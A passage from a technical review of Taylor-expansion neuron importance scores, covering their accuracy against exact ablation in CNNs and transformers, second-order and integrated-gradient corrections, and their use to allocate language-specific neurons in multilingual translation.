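Molchanov and colleagues also found a Pearson correlation of 0.925 between the gate score and the exact squared change in loss on ResNet-101. Their conclusion that they could predict the change for every neuron almost exactly is too strong, since a correlation of 0.925 leaves about 14 per cent of the variance unexplained, and a few very large values can dominate a correlation between squared quantities. The rankings seem fairly robust. When the researchers recomputed the exact effects on test images instead of training images, the table's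 entries moved by 0.04 on average and the order of the methods stayed the same.

### What differs between the two scores

The gap is surprising at first, because by the chain rule both scores come from the same product, g·h. With x̂ for the map after the mean and standard deviation have been taken out, the output of batch normalisation is h = γ·x̂ + β, and the slope with respect to a gate on that output is

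Σ g·h = γ·∂L/∂γ + β·∂L/∂β,

where the sum runs over positions and images. The gradients of two parameters are enough to compute it, so there is no need to store the activations for the score.

The 2016 score takes the absolute value for each image, whereas the gate score averages over a batch of images before squaring. The gate score also sums g·h over the positions of a map instead of averaging, but that affects only comparisons between layers. It cannot explain why the 2016 score also did worse within layers, at 0.586 against the gate score's 0.870 on ResNet-101.

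The order of averaging and squaring explains a small part of that difference. A variant of the gate score that squared the slope for each image separately reached a correlation of 0.817 within the layers of ResNet-101. Letting positive and negative values cancel over a batch before squaring raised this by about 0.05. On VGG11-BN, it raised the correlation from 0.800 to 0.974. Some gain makes sense because exact ablation also measures a net change over all images, but on DenseNet-201 the variant did better, at 0.898 against 0.849.

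Most of the gap on ResNet-101 must therefore have another cause, most likely where the researchers measured h and g. The 2019 paper describes the older method only as a Taylor expansion applied to layer outputs, which could mean the output of the convolution, before batch normalisation. A separate experiment in the same paper shows how much measuring there would matter.

### Before or after normalisation

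In this experiment, Molchanov and colleagues used ResNet-18, a smaller network with skip connections, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each block contains two convolutions with a batch normalisation layer between them. For the first convolution, the score's correlation with exact ablation was 0.955 with the gate after that layer and 0.275 with the gate before it. For the second convolution, the correlation was 0.811 in both cases because its gate did not move.

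The paper concludes that the normalisation layer strongly affects the score, and the arithmetic of batch normalisation suggests how. Suppose a gate α multiplies a feature map just before the layer. Halving α halves the map's values, but it also halves their mean and standard deviation, so the normalised map comes out the same:

BN(α·x) = BN(x) for every α > 0.

The loss then stays constant as α falls from 1 towards 0, and jumps only when α reaches 0 and the map becomes all zeros. The slope at α = 1 is therefore zero, however important the map is. This applies whenever the layer uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, as it does during training, when the method collects its gradients.

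Two other results fit this explanation. A flat function has no curvature, so a second-order term shouldn't help, and the second-order score reached only 0.376 with the gate before normalisation. Flatness also makes g·h sum to zero over the batch, but not necessarily for each image. Squaring the slope separately for each image should therefore avoid much of the loss of correlation, and for that variant the correlation fell only from 0.775 to 0.642.

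Transformers also have residual connections and normalisation layers, so the good correlations on VGG-16 may not carry over to them. But this particular failure probably doesn't carry over either. A transformer's normalisation layer rescales the whole vector of one token, to which thousands of neurons contribute, so it does not cancel a change in a single neuron's output. There is also usually no normalisation layer between a feed-forward neuron's activation and the output vector that it scales. In transformers too, though, two scores with almost the same formula can differ greatly in accuracy depending on where in the network the researcher computes them, so a paper that uses "the Taylor criterion" needs to specify which activation it used.

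### Later tests gave lower figures

In *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on part of ResNet-32, another network with skip connections. They masked each neuron's output in the first convolutional layer and the next three blocks, and recorded the change in loss. Within layers, the Taylor score's correlation with this change was 0.41 on CIFAR-10 and 0.29 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. Across layers, the raw correlations were 0.08 and −0.16, and ℓ2 normalisation raised them to 0.43 and 0.44. But they computed the score from weights and their gradients, summed for each neuron, so this does not directly test g·h. Their second-order method did only somewhat better within layers, at 0.42 and 0.44.

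*Shannon observables* (2025) did use activations. It reports the drop in accuracy from disabling 50 neurons in each of three hidden layers of one network. The mean absolute value of g·h had correlations of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.30 with this drop, and only the last was statistically significant. However, the score estimates changes in loss, so it would be expected to do worse at predicting drops in accuracy.

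Neither result overturns the high correlations from 2019, but they suggest that 0.73 and 0.965 are each specific to one network, dataset and version of the score, and that a new application needs its own comparison with exact ablation.

### Why single scores don't add up for groups

Even a perfect estimate of each neuron's individual effect would not give the effect of removing several together, because it omits their interactions, such as the pair terms that Le Cun and colleagues dropped. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) traces these interactions to the later parts of the network that the neurons share. VGG-16's feature maps form 8.9 million pairs, and Llama-2-7B's feed-forward neurons form about 62 billion.

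The problem is clearest with redundant neurons. Suppose two neurons each contribute 2 to the output z, so z = 4, and the loss is again log(1 + e^−z), which is now 0.018. The network is confident, so the slope of the loss is close to zero.

| Removed | z afterwards | Taylor estimate of the rise in loss | Exact rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron alone | 2 | 0.036 | 0.109 |
| Both neurons | 0 | 0.072 | 0.675 |

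The exact effect of removing both neurons is about three times the sum of their separate exact effects and more than nine times the sum of the estimates. Removing either neuron alone appears to matter little because the other is still there. If a researcher removes one and reruns the backward pass, the slope at z = 2 is steeper and the remaining neuron's score rises from 0.036 to 0.238. Rescoring after each removal therefore captures much of the interaction left out of the original scores.

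Experiments on real networks support this. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 without retraining, either recomputing the scores as they pruned or using one ranking computed at the start. The fixed rankings did clearly worse, even when they came from exact ablation. Much of the problem therefore comes from measuring neurons one at a time, and would remain if the Taylor approximation had no error.

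Molchanov and colleagues also removed 10,000 of the 20,096 feature maps they considered in ResNet-101. Removing 100 at a time, and updating the scores and training the network in between, gave a final ImageNet error of 24.62 per cent, compared with 22.63 per cent for the full network. Removing all 10,000 at once and then retraining gave 25.3 per cent, 0.68 percentage points worse than removing them gradually. They attribute the difference to rescoring, but gradual removal also let the network adapt between removals, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

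Removing neurons one at a time may be good enough when removing only a few. The first layer of LeNet3, a tiny network, has just 16 maps, so the researchers could try every possible combination of maps to remove. For small removals, the best combination was not much better than the one they reached by repeatedly removing the map whose removal did the least harm.

*SOSP* (2021) adds to the score an estimate of how each group of weights that might be removed interacts with all the other groups combined. A variant of backpropagation can compute this without computing each pair separately. The estimate treats the whole network as if it were being removed, so it suits heavy pruning better than a search for a few hundred neurons. It also sums the interactions before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative ones can cancel.

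This matters for work on languages because researchers often score each neuron once and then silence hundreds or thousands together. If a model has two redundant sets of neurons for French, both may score low and be left out. Silencing the high-scoring neurons together may also have a much larger or smaller effect than their scores suggest.

### How much the pruning results prove

Both Molchanov papers also support the score by showing that networks pruned with it still work well. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues cut AlexNet to 41 per cent of its feature maps, and its accuracy on the flowers dataset fell only from 80.1 to 79.8 per cent. The score's advantage over random pruning was smaller on ImageNet, at most 4 percentage points for networks needing the same amount of computation. The 2019 method removed 30 per cent of ResNet-101's parameters and 40 per cent of its computation while raising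 the error by only 0.02 points.

However, these networks were trained further during or after pruning, which can repair a poor choice of what to remove. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested how much the choice matters after retraining. They removed half the filters in each layer in many random combinations, recorded the loss, retrained each network and measured its accuracy. If exact ablation were a good guide, the combinations with the lowest loss straight after removal should have been the most accurate after retraining. Kendall's correlation between initial loss and final accuracy was only 0.02 for ResNet-56, 0.01 for VGG-19 and 0.19 for ResNet-18. With VGG-19, 71 per cent of the random combinations ended up more accurate than the one with the lowest initial loss.

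A pruned network can therefore be accurate after retraining even if the ranking was poor, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well the Taylor score estimates ablation. Feng and colleagues add that exact ablation remains a useful target when the network is not retrained. Researchers looking for language-specific neurons usually silence the neurons and test the model without retraining it.

Pruning without retraining gives better evidence. In one such test on LeNet3, Molchanov and colleagues removed feature maps and neurons one after another until the training loss reached 1.0. The 2019 Taylor score allowed nearly as many removals as exact ablation, while choosing by weight size did no better than choosing at random.

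## Where does the estimate go wrong in transformers, and what corrects it?

The remainder, ½·L″(ξ)·h², is small when the activation h is small or when the loss curves little between h and zero. ReLU guarantees neither condition in a transformer, although the usual reason for dropping the remainder is that ReLU neurons keep it small.

### What lies between a neuron and the loss

The neuron's own ReLU doesn't affect the remainder, because ablation changes the activation after the ReLU has acted. The defence can therefore only apply to ReLUs in later layers, and many language models don't use ReLU at all. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, which multiplies the neuron's weighted sum x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Llama and Qwen use SiLU, which multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^−x). Both are smooth functions similar to ReLU, but at x = −1, ReLU gives 0, GELU gives −0.16 and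 SiLU gives −0.27. The estimate is exact when h = 0, but this rarely happens in these models.

Normalisation layers add curvature because they roughly divide a token's vector by its length. Suppose a neuron adds a term of length 1 at right angles to the rest of the vector, which has length 10. The whole vector then has length √101 ≈ 10.05, so removing the term shortens it by about 0.05. The slope at the actual activation predicts a shortening of about 0.10, twice the true value. This error hardly matters for a single neuron, because the length changes by only half a per cent, but it matters more for larger components such as attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that zeroing a head in the last layer of a small model could shorten the vector by about 5 per cent, and that zeroing changed the length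 more than other replacements did.

### Saturation

The loss can cause much larger errors. Suppose one neuron with h = 10 supplies the whole output, so z = 10, and the loss is again log(1 + e^−z). The network gives the right answer a probability of 0.99995, and the slope of the loss is only −0.000045, so the estimated effect of zeroing the neuron is 0.00045. But zeroing it takes z to 0 and the probability to 0.5, which raises the loss by 0.693, about 1,500 times the estimate. This error is due to saturation, meaning that the loss curve is nearly flat at z = 10 but much steeper near z = 0.

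Few neurons carry a whole prediction. If ten neurons each contribute 1 to the same z, the estimate for each is 0.000045 and the exact effect is 0.000078, which is 1.7 times as large. When the network is confident, the loss is close to e^−z, and removing a contribution c multiplies it by e^c. The ratio of exact effect to estimate is then about

(e^c − 1)/c,

as long as the network stays confident after the removal. For c = 0.1 the ratio is 1.05. Saturation in the loss therefore hardly affects the scores of neurons with small contributions, but it can hide a neuron with a large one. It can also hide a group, as it did with the two redundant neurons earlier.

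### Replacing an activation with something other than zero

Most tests of the first-order estimate in language models do not use zeroing. If r is the value that replaces h, the estimate in its general form is

L(r) − L(h) ≈ g·(r − h).

Setting r = 0 gives −g·h. Attribution patching takes r from a run on another input, usually a prompt that differs in one word or name. Activation patching measures the exact effect of the same replacement.

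When patching replaces an activation h with r, the remainder is ½·L″(ξ)·(r − h)², so it depends on how far the activation moves. If a neuron has the value 2 on one prompt and 1.8 on the other, patching moves it by 0.2 and zeroing moves it by 2. If the curvature is constant, the remainder is 100 times larger for zeroing, and ten times larger as a share of the estimate. If the neuron is active on one prompt and silent on the other, patching and zeroing move it by the same amount. Error rates for attribution patching are therefore only indirect evidence of the Taylor score's error rates.

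In an early test, reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored the connections between components of a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were typically about twice the exact effects. When the researchers moved an activation gradually to its replacement value, the effect grew quickly and then levelled off, so an estimate based on the slope at the start was too large. This is the opposite of the error for a saturated neuron, where the estimate is too small.

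Syed and colleagues also point out that the method fails completely when researchers measure an intervention's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance between the new and original predictions like the one Theis and colleagues used in pruning. The divergence has zero slope when nothing has changed, so every estimate is zero.

Even with such a weak fit, attribution patching did better than a much slower method on two of three tasks at recovering known circuits, the sets of connections that earlier studies had identified for a task. A ranking can be useful even when the individual estimates are poor, as long as the important components still come near the top.

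### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two reasons why attribution patching ranks some components far too low. One is saturated attention. An attention head scores how well a query vector from the current token matches a key vector from each token it can see, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When only one key changes, its weight follows the same S-shaped curve as the probability in the saturation example. If there are two keys and one scores 10 higher than the other, its weight is 0.99995. Lowering its score until the two are equal reduces the weight by about 0.5, but the estimate from the slope is a reduction of only 0.00045.

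One fix is to compute the softmax exactly. For each replaced key or query, this means recalculating the attention weights and multiplying their change by the gradient of the loss with respect to them. Doing this for every key and query takes less computation than two forward passes, and it removed most of the worst errors for attention components in Pythia-12B. It does not help with feed-forward neurons, because they influence keys and queries in later layers through the residual stream, and their scores still rely on the slope of the softmax there.

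The other cause is cancellation. A neuron affects the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers' response to it. Suppose the direct effect raises the loss by 1.00 and the indirect effect lowers it by 0.90, so the exact total is 0.10. If the linear estimate overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

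To find such neurons, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows back through that layer's contribution. With L layers, a neuron's score is the sum of the absolute values of its L estimates, divided by L − 1. In a 12-layer version of the example, suppose the whole indirect effect runs through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is 1.10/11 = 0.10, ten times the original estimate. The score would also be 0.10 if the two effects really did cancel to 0.01, so GradDrop is better for listing candidates than for estimating the effect of ablation.

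Kramár and colleagues tested feed-forward neurons by comparing a prompt asking for Barcelona's country with one asking for Beijing's. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop sharply improved the ranks of the three neurons that the basic method had most underrated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which indicates heavy cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

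Such failures were uncommon. Finding 90 per cent of the most important components took far less computation than finding all of them, because only a small minority had been ranked much too low. The basic method did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text than on the city prompts. Cancellation depended on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of GradDrop. This is reassuring for the search for language-specific neurons, where researchers average scores over many texts.

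### How large the errors are

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error for several kinds of component. They replaced one token of a prompt with a random one and compared the estimated effect of patching each component with the exact effect. The table gives median relative errors before and after a second-order correction that adds the leading part of the remainder.

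| Component | Model | First-order error | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neuron, after GELU | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Feed-forward neuron, after GELU | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Feed-forward neuron, before GELU | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Feed-forward neuron, before GELU | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Feed-forward neuron, before GELU | GPT-2 | 32.8% | 12.1% |
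| Attention head | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention head | GPT-2 | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention head | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Attention head | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Whole feed-forward block | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Whole residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |
| Whole residual stream | GPT-2 | 42.1% | 14.2% |

The Taylor score uses the activation after the non-linear function, where the errors were only 4 to 6 per cent. Using the weighted sum before the function makes the estimate much worse, although the exact effect of patching is the same in both cases. For example, if a GELU neuron's weighted sum moves from 3 to −3, its activation falls by 3.0, but the slope at 3 predicts a fall of 6.1. Kramár and colleagues used the activation after the function for this reason.

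A larger model gave even smaller errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched all 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B. The estimate's errors added up to 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of the total size of the exact effects, depending on the task. But they measured the difference between the model's raw scores for two answers, which is a linear function of the network's final outputs. The log-probability loss is a nonlinear function of those outputs, so the error of a Taylor score may be larger.

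The most direct evidence on zeroing comes from attention heads. Zhang and Wang repeated their test with zeros and with values from another prompt. The name sentences are like the one about Mary and John that Li and Janson used.

| Model and prompts | Zero: first-order error | Zero: after correction | Other prompt: first-order error | Other prompt: after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name sentences | 13.2% | 2.2% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
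| Pythia-410M, name sentences | 9.4% | 4.7% | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual prompts | 19.2% | 4.1% | 17.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, separate check | 18.3% | 3.8% | 16.1% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 13.8% | 1.6% | 12.8% | 1.4% |

Zeroing gave errors of 9 to 19 per cent, usually somewhat larger than those from another prompt. In the separate check on Gemma-2-2B, the error from zeroing was more than twice the 7.4 per cent from random-token replacement. Neither paper reports the same test for single feed-forward neurons. Zeroing those neurons probably gives larger errors than the 4 to 6 per cent in the first table, but how much larger would have to be measured directly.

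*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests that the choice of replacement matters more when average activations are further from zero. It silenced the 1 per cent of units most involved in a grammatical task, once with zeros and once with a single average activation. In Llama, Mistral and three other model families, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999, because the average was almost zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differed clearly from zero. However, even when the overall average is near zero, an individual neuron's value on another prompt may not be.

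*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested the estimate on a token's whole residual vector rather than on a neuron. It scaled the vector towards zero at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, in eight worked solutions to maths problems. The median effect stayed within about 10 per cent of the first-order prediction. This looks much better than the 42 to 45 per cent that Zhang and Wang found for the residual stream, but a median effect can match the prediction even when many individual estimates are far too high or too low. The test also covered only the quarter of cases with the largest effects.

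*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) removed features one at a time in four language models. Features are patterns that a separately trained network picks out of a model's activations. Gradient-based predictions of a removal's effect had the right sign far more often than predictions from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations.

Errors can also be larger for the heads at the top of a ranking than for typical heads. Across 14 combinations of model and task, Zhang and Wang found that the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects was between 7 and 69 per cent of the whole range of effects. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest exact effect on the name sentences, at 0.765, but its estimate of 0.174 ranked it 27th. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

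### Does the curvature come from the neuron or from later layers?

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from the network downstream of a component, and much less from the component's own non-linear function. In the three model families they tested, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting estimates with the curvature of the neuron's function alone produced errors above 750 per cent.

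The comparison is weaker than it looks. If a neuron's activation is h = f(x), where x is its weighted sum, the chain rule gives the curvature of the loss with respect to x as

L″(h)·f′(x)² + g·f″(x).

The first term comes from the later layers, and the second is the neuron's own curvature, f″(x), multiplied by the gradient g. Zhang and Wang compared the total with f″(x) alone. Since g varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, the correlation could be close to zero even if the second term made up the whole total. Leaving out g could also explain why the local correction did so badly.

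Their own error rates suggest that the neuron's activation function matters a great deal. In Pythia-410M, the error fell from 35.2 to 4.3 per cent when they measured after GELU instead of before. The claim about later layers is more convincing for attention heads, whose outputs don't pass through such a function. It must also hold for the Taylor score, because only the later layers can cause a remainder when h is ablated. For most feed-forward neurons, though, that remainder seems to be small.

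### Adding the second-order term

The leading term of the remainder is ½·L″(h)·d², where d = r − h is the change in the activation. Computing it takes two backpropagation passes. The first gives the gradient g and keeps a record of the calculation. The second runs back through the product g·d and gives the second derivative times d, called a Hessian-vector product. Multiplying this by d and halving the result gives the correction. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass.

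This term brought the estimates for the two-neuron network to +0.931 and −0.171, close to the exact effects of +1.000 and −0.186.

Zhang and Wang also use the correction to judge whether an estimate can be trusted. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

|½·L″(h)·d²| / |g·d|.

A score near 0 suggests an accurate estimate, and a score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. The two neurons score 0.73 and 0.37, and their actual errors are 0.86 and 0.31 times their estimates. Zhang and Wang tested the score on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the components whose error exceeded half the true effect, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had an error that large.

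They propose computing the score for every component and then correcting only those above the threshold. This saves little computation because the numerator of the score is the correction, so computing every score already requires computing every correction.

The second-order term cannot fully correct the estimate for a strongly saturated neuron. For the neuron with h = 10, the correction of 0.0023 raises the estimate from 0.00045 to 0.0027, still far below the true value of 0.693. The reliability score is 5, which does indicate that the estimate is unreliable. The correction can also overshoot. On the name sentences in Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the top five heads from 22 to 47 per cent. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and remeasuring the slope and curvature at each step reduced the error to 18 per cent.

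### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids second derivatives by averaging the slope over the whole path from h to r:

L(r) − L(h) = (r − h) × the average of g between h and r.

This is exact by the fundamental theorem of calculus, but in practice, measuring the slope at a limited number of points makes the result approximate. For the saturated neuron, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Estimated rise in loss |
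|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.00045 |
| With second-order term | 0.0027 |
| Second-order term in five steps | 0.531 |
| Integrated gradients, ten evenly spaced points | 0.683 |
| Exact ablation | 0.693 |

On language models, Zhang and Wang compared the five-step correction with ten-point integrated gradients, which needs the same number of backward passes. The two were statistically tied on seven tasks, and the five-step correction was better on two. Both left large errors on factual prompts. With integrated gradients, the error for the top five heads was 32 to 64 per cent in three models. Integrated gradients becomes exact with enough points, so errors this large suggest that the loss bends very sharply along the path, or that the estimate and the exact measurement did not represent quite the same intervention. In either case, we can learn little about ordinary curvature from these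 figures.

A more basic drawback of integrated gradients is that, for a single neuron, it takes more computation than exact ablation. Each point on the path needs a forward and a backward pass in which only that neuron has changed, so ten points need ten of each. Exact ablation needs one forward pass and has no approximation error. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten-point integrated gradients would take about 25 days on one GPU to score every head in an 8-billion-parameter model for one task. Exact patching of the same heads would take a small fraction of that time. Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction has the same drawback.

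Moving all the neurons along their paths at once takes only ten passes in total, but each neuron's score then also depends on what happens to the others. A single Hessian-vector product for all neurons has the same problem. In the two-neuron network, it adds half of each pair term to each neuron's score and gives +0.734 and −0.367. These add up to 0.367, close to the exact rise of 0.380 from removing both neurons. They are poor estimates of the effect of removing each neuron alone, and the one for neuron 2 is worse than the first-order estimate of −0.269. Researchers can therefore use the combined calculation when they plan to silence a whole group, and the isolated correction when they want to rank single neurons.

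Flipping the sign of each neuron's change at random and averaging over many products can separate the neurons, because the pair terms cancel on average. But the pair terms still add noise to each product. In one test, Zhang and colleagues found that the typical ratio of pair terms to a component's own curvature rose from 5.8 to 77.2 as the number of heads went from 32 to 1,152. Averaging out that much noise would take many products. On their hardware, one product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, although they ran the measurements in batches and the products one at a time.

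### Checking the top of the ranking exactly

The most practical correction is to use the Taylor score as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by their estimates, then measure their actual effects by patching them one at a time, starting from the top. This removes components whose estimates were too high. At ten passes a second, zeroing the top 1,000 feed-forward neurons in Llama-2-7B one at a time would take less than two minutes per batch, compared with almost ten hours for all of them.

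A comparison by Zhang and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B supports this approach. Applying the second-order correction to the 256 highest-ranked neurons took about 19 seconds per layer, while measuring the highest-ranked neurons exactly took 1.3 to 2.6 seconds and left a smaller total error.

The researchers also found a way to improve the estimates for neurons they had not measured. On a single prompt, the errors for many neurons had the same sign. They therefore measured 64 neurons from all parts of the ranking and added the median error to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. They used the other 192 measurements in their budget on the top-ranked neurons. This reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same time on top-ranked neurons alone. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction matters little for finding only the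 top neurons. Part of the shared error may also come from rounding, because every exact effect is a difference from the same original run. When the researchers recalculated the final outputs at higher precision, the improvement shrank to between 10 and 23 per cent.

Averaging over more texts does not necessarily remove the error. For attention heads, Zhang and colleagues found that the errors left after averaging over 100 prompts mostly had the same sign. Correcting for each head's average error, learned from separate prompts, reduced the error in these averages by 75 to 79 per cent on factual prompts, but increased it by 52 per cent in one model on the name sentences. A correction learned from one set of texts can make the estimate worse on another, which is a reason to repeat the exact measurements for each language.

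Exactly checking only the top-ranked neurons misses important ones that the score ranked low. To look for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the unchecked components. For each component, they compare the average effect of groups with and without it. The difference approximates the component's own effect if interactions are weak. They use the spread of the results to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component they might have missed.

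## How was the score used to find language-specific neurons in a translation model?

In 2021, Xie and colleagues used the Taylor score to try to improve a single network that translates between many languages. They thought that training shared parameters on every language at once produces values that work acceptably for all of them but are not the best for any. Earlier remedies gave each language extra parts, such as its own attention blocks or adapters (small added layers), so the model grew with every new language. Xie and colleagues instead used the score to choose existing neurons to reserve for particular languages.

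### From scores to assignments

Their models are transformers with a six-layer encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a six-layer decoder, which writes the translation while attending to the encoder's output. They scored neurons in the attention blocks as well as the feed-forward blocks. They also treated each direction of translation, such as Italian to English, as a separate language pair. The method has five steps:

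1. Train one model on all the pairs together.
2. For each pair, compute every neuron's mean Taylor score, |g·h|, over that pair's training examples.
3. Average each neuron's scores over all pairs, and label the top 90 per cent of neurons in each layer general.
4. For each remaining neuron, multiply its highest score on any pair by k = 0.7, and assign the neuron to every pair with a score above the result.
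5. Train the model further on all pairs. For a sentence from one pair, use only the general neurons and the neurons assigned to that pair, and set the others to zero. Do the same when the finished model translates.

Ranking neurons within a layer avoids comparing raw scores between layers, which had worked badly in VGG-16. For example, if a layer has 30 neurons and the model translates from English into three languages, the rule labels 27 neurons general, including neuron A below. The other three, B, C and D, have the lowest averages.

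| Neuron | Scores for languages 1, 2 and 3 | Average | 0.7 × highest score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.85 | not needed | general |
| B | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.42 | language 1 |
| C | 0.30, 0.28, 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.21 | languages 1 and 2 |
| D | 0.02, 0.01, 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.056 | language 3 |

The method assigns neuron D to language 3, even though D hardly matters to any language, because the threshold depends only on the neuron's own highest score. Later work on large language models used a rule based on the variance of the scores across languages, which would rank D near the bottom.

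The opposite error is also possible. If neuron B scored 1.50 on language 1 instead of 0.60, its average would be 0.57. That could easily put it in the top 90 per cent, so the rule would classify it as general even though it had become more specific to language 1. With twelve languages, a neuron that matters to only one has an average of about a twelfth of its score on that language. The method selects language-specific neurons only from the least important tenth of each layer, so it may miss some of the most specialised ones.

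### Did the allocation improve translation?

Xie and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In the many-to-many setting, one model translated in eight directions among English, Italian, Romanian and Dutch, with about 217,000 to 237,000 sentence pairs for each pair of languages. In the one-to-many setting, a model translated from English into twelve European languages, with 600,000 sentence pairs per language from European Parliament proceedings. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a 0-to-100 score based on how many short word sequences in a translation also appear in a human reference translation.

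They also ran the method with the mean absolute value of the activation h in place of the Taylor score.

| System | Many-to-many: BLEU | Many-to-many: parameters | One-to-many: BLEU | One-to-many: parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each pair | 27.04 | 466.4M | 35.70 | 746.8M |
| One shared model (the baseline) | 28.87 | 64.7M | 36.26 | 90.4M |
| Separate attention blocks for each target language | 29.43 | 121.4M | 36.43 | 273.8M |
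| Adapters | 29.65 | 77.4M | 36.49 | 109.5M |
| Allocation by mean absolute activation | 29.89 | 64.7M | 36.66 | 90.4M |
| Allocation by Taylor score | 30.12 | 64.7M | 36.58 | 90.4M |

Allocating neurons to languages improved on the baseline in both settings without adding parameters, but the choice of score made little difference. In the many-to-many setting, the gain was 1.25 points with the Taylor score and 1.02 with mean activation, and the Taylor score did better in all eight directions, by 0.05 to 0.52 points. In the one-to-many setting, the gain was 0.32 points with the Taylor score and 0.40 with mean activation, which did better for eight of the twelve languages.

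We would expect this similarity if the two scores pick out mostly the same neurons. In VGG-16, Molchanov and colleagues found that the score closely followed the activation among the lowest-scoring tenth of feature maps, and this method also looks for language-specific neurons in the lowest-scoring tenth. Xie and colleagues do not report how far the two sets of neurons overlapped or compare the Taylor score with exact ablation in their models, so the BLEU results are the only evidence that the gradient adds anything here.

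Some of the reported gains are also uncertain. The paper claims that the method beat the baseline on every pair in the one-to-many setting, but in its results the Taylor version scored slightly lower on Slovak (41.91 against 42.05) and Swedish (33.07 against 33.16). It gives one result per system and no significance tests, so differences this small may be noise.

The proportion of general neurons mattered more than the choice of score. Many-to-many BLEU was 29.94 with 80 per cent general neurons, 30.11 with 90 per cent and 29.64 with 95 per cent. For seven of the eight directions, the 90 per cent figures are identical to the test results in the main comparison. Xie and colleagues therefore seem to have compared these settings on the test set, which would give their method a small advantage over the baseline.

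They also widened the feed-forward blocks, bringing the model to 102.1 million parameters, closer to the size of the model with adapters. This raised the one-to-many average to 36.91. But they don't report a baseline of the same width, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the allocation and how much from the extra width.

### How much sharing was best?

The value of k controls how many pairs share each of the remaining neurons. At k = 0, every pair shares every neuron, and as k approaches 1, each neuron is assigned only to the pair on which it scores highest. For both scores, average many-to-many BLEU rose as k increased to 0.7 and then fell. Xie and colleagues attribute the fall to neurons being assigned to too few pairs to capture what similar languages have in common.

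Assigning neurons by language pair also worked better than assigning them by source or target language alone, which gave lower scores in almost every direction. The worst variant assigned encoder neurons by source language and decoder neurons by target language. The researchers suggest that the separately chosen encoder and decoder neurons did not work well together.

### Where were the language-specific neurons?

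To locate the specialisation, Xie and colleagues took the neurons outside the general set and calculated the share that the average language pair used. A share near 1 means nearly all pairs used these neurons, and a low share means they were divided up between pairs.

In the attention blocks, the share was close to 1 in both the encoder and the decoder. In the feed-forward blocks it fell with depth, so the later feed-forward blocks were the most language-specific. But the share for whole layers was low in the first and last layers and highest in the third or fourth. These results are hard to reconcile, because if attention is shared everywhere and feed-forward sharing declines with depth, the first layer should be the most shared, unless attention there is less shared than "close to 1" suggests.

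The result for attention may be misleading. Unlike feed-forward neurons, an attention block's outputs do not each pass through a non-linear function, so a language's contribution could be spread across all of them, making every output look shared between languages.

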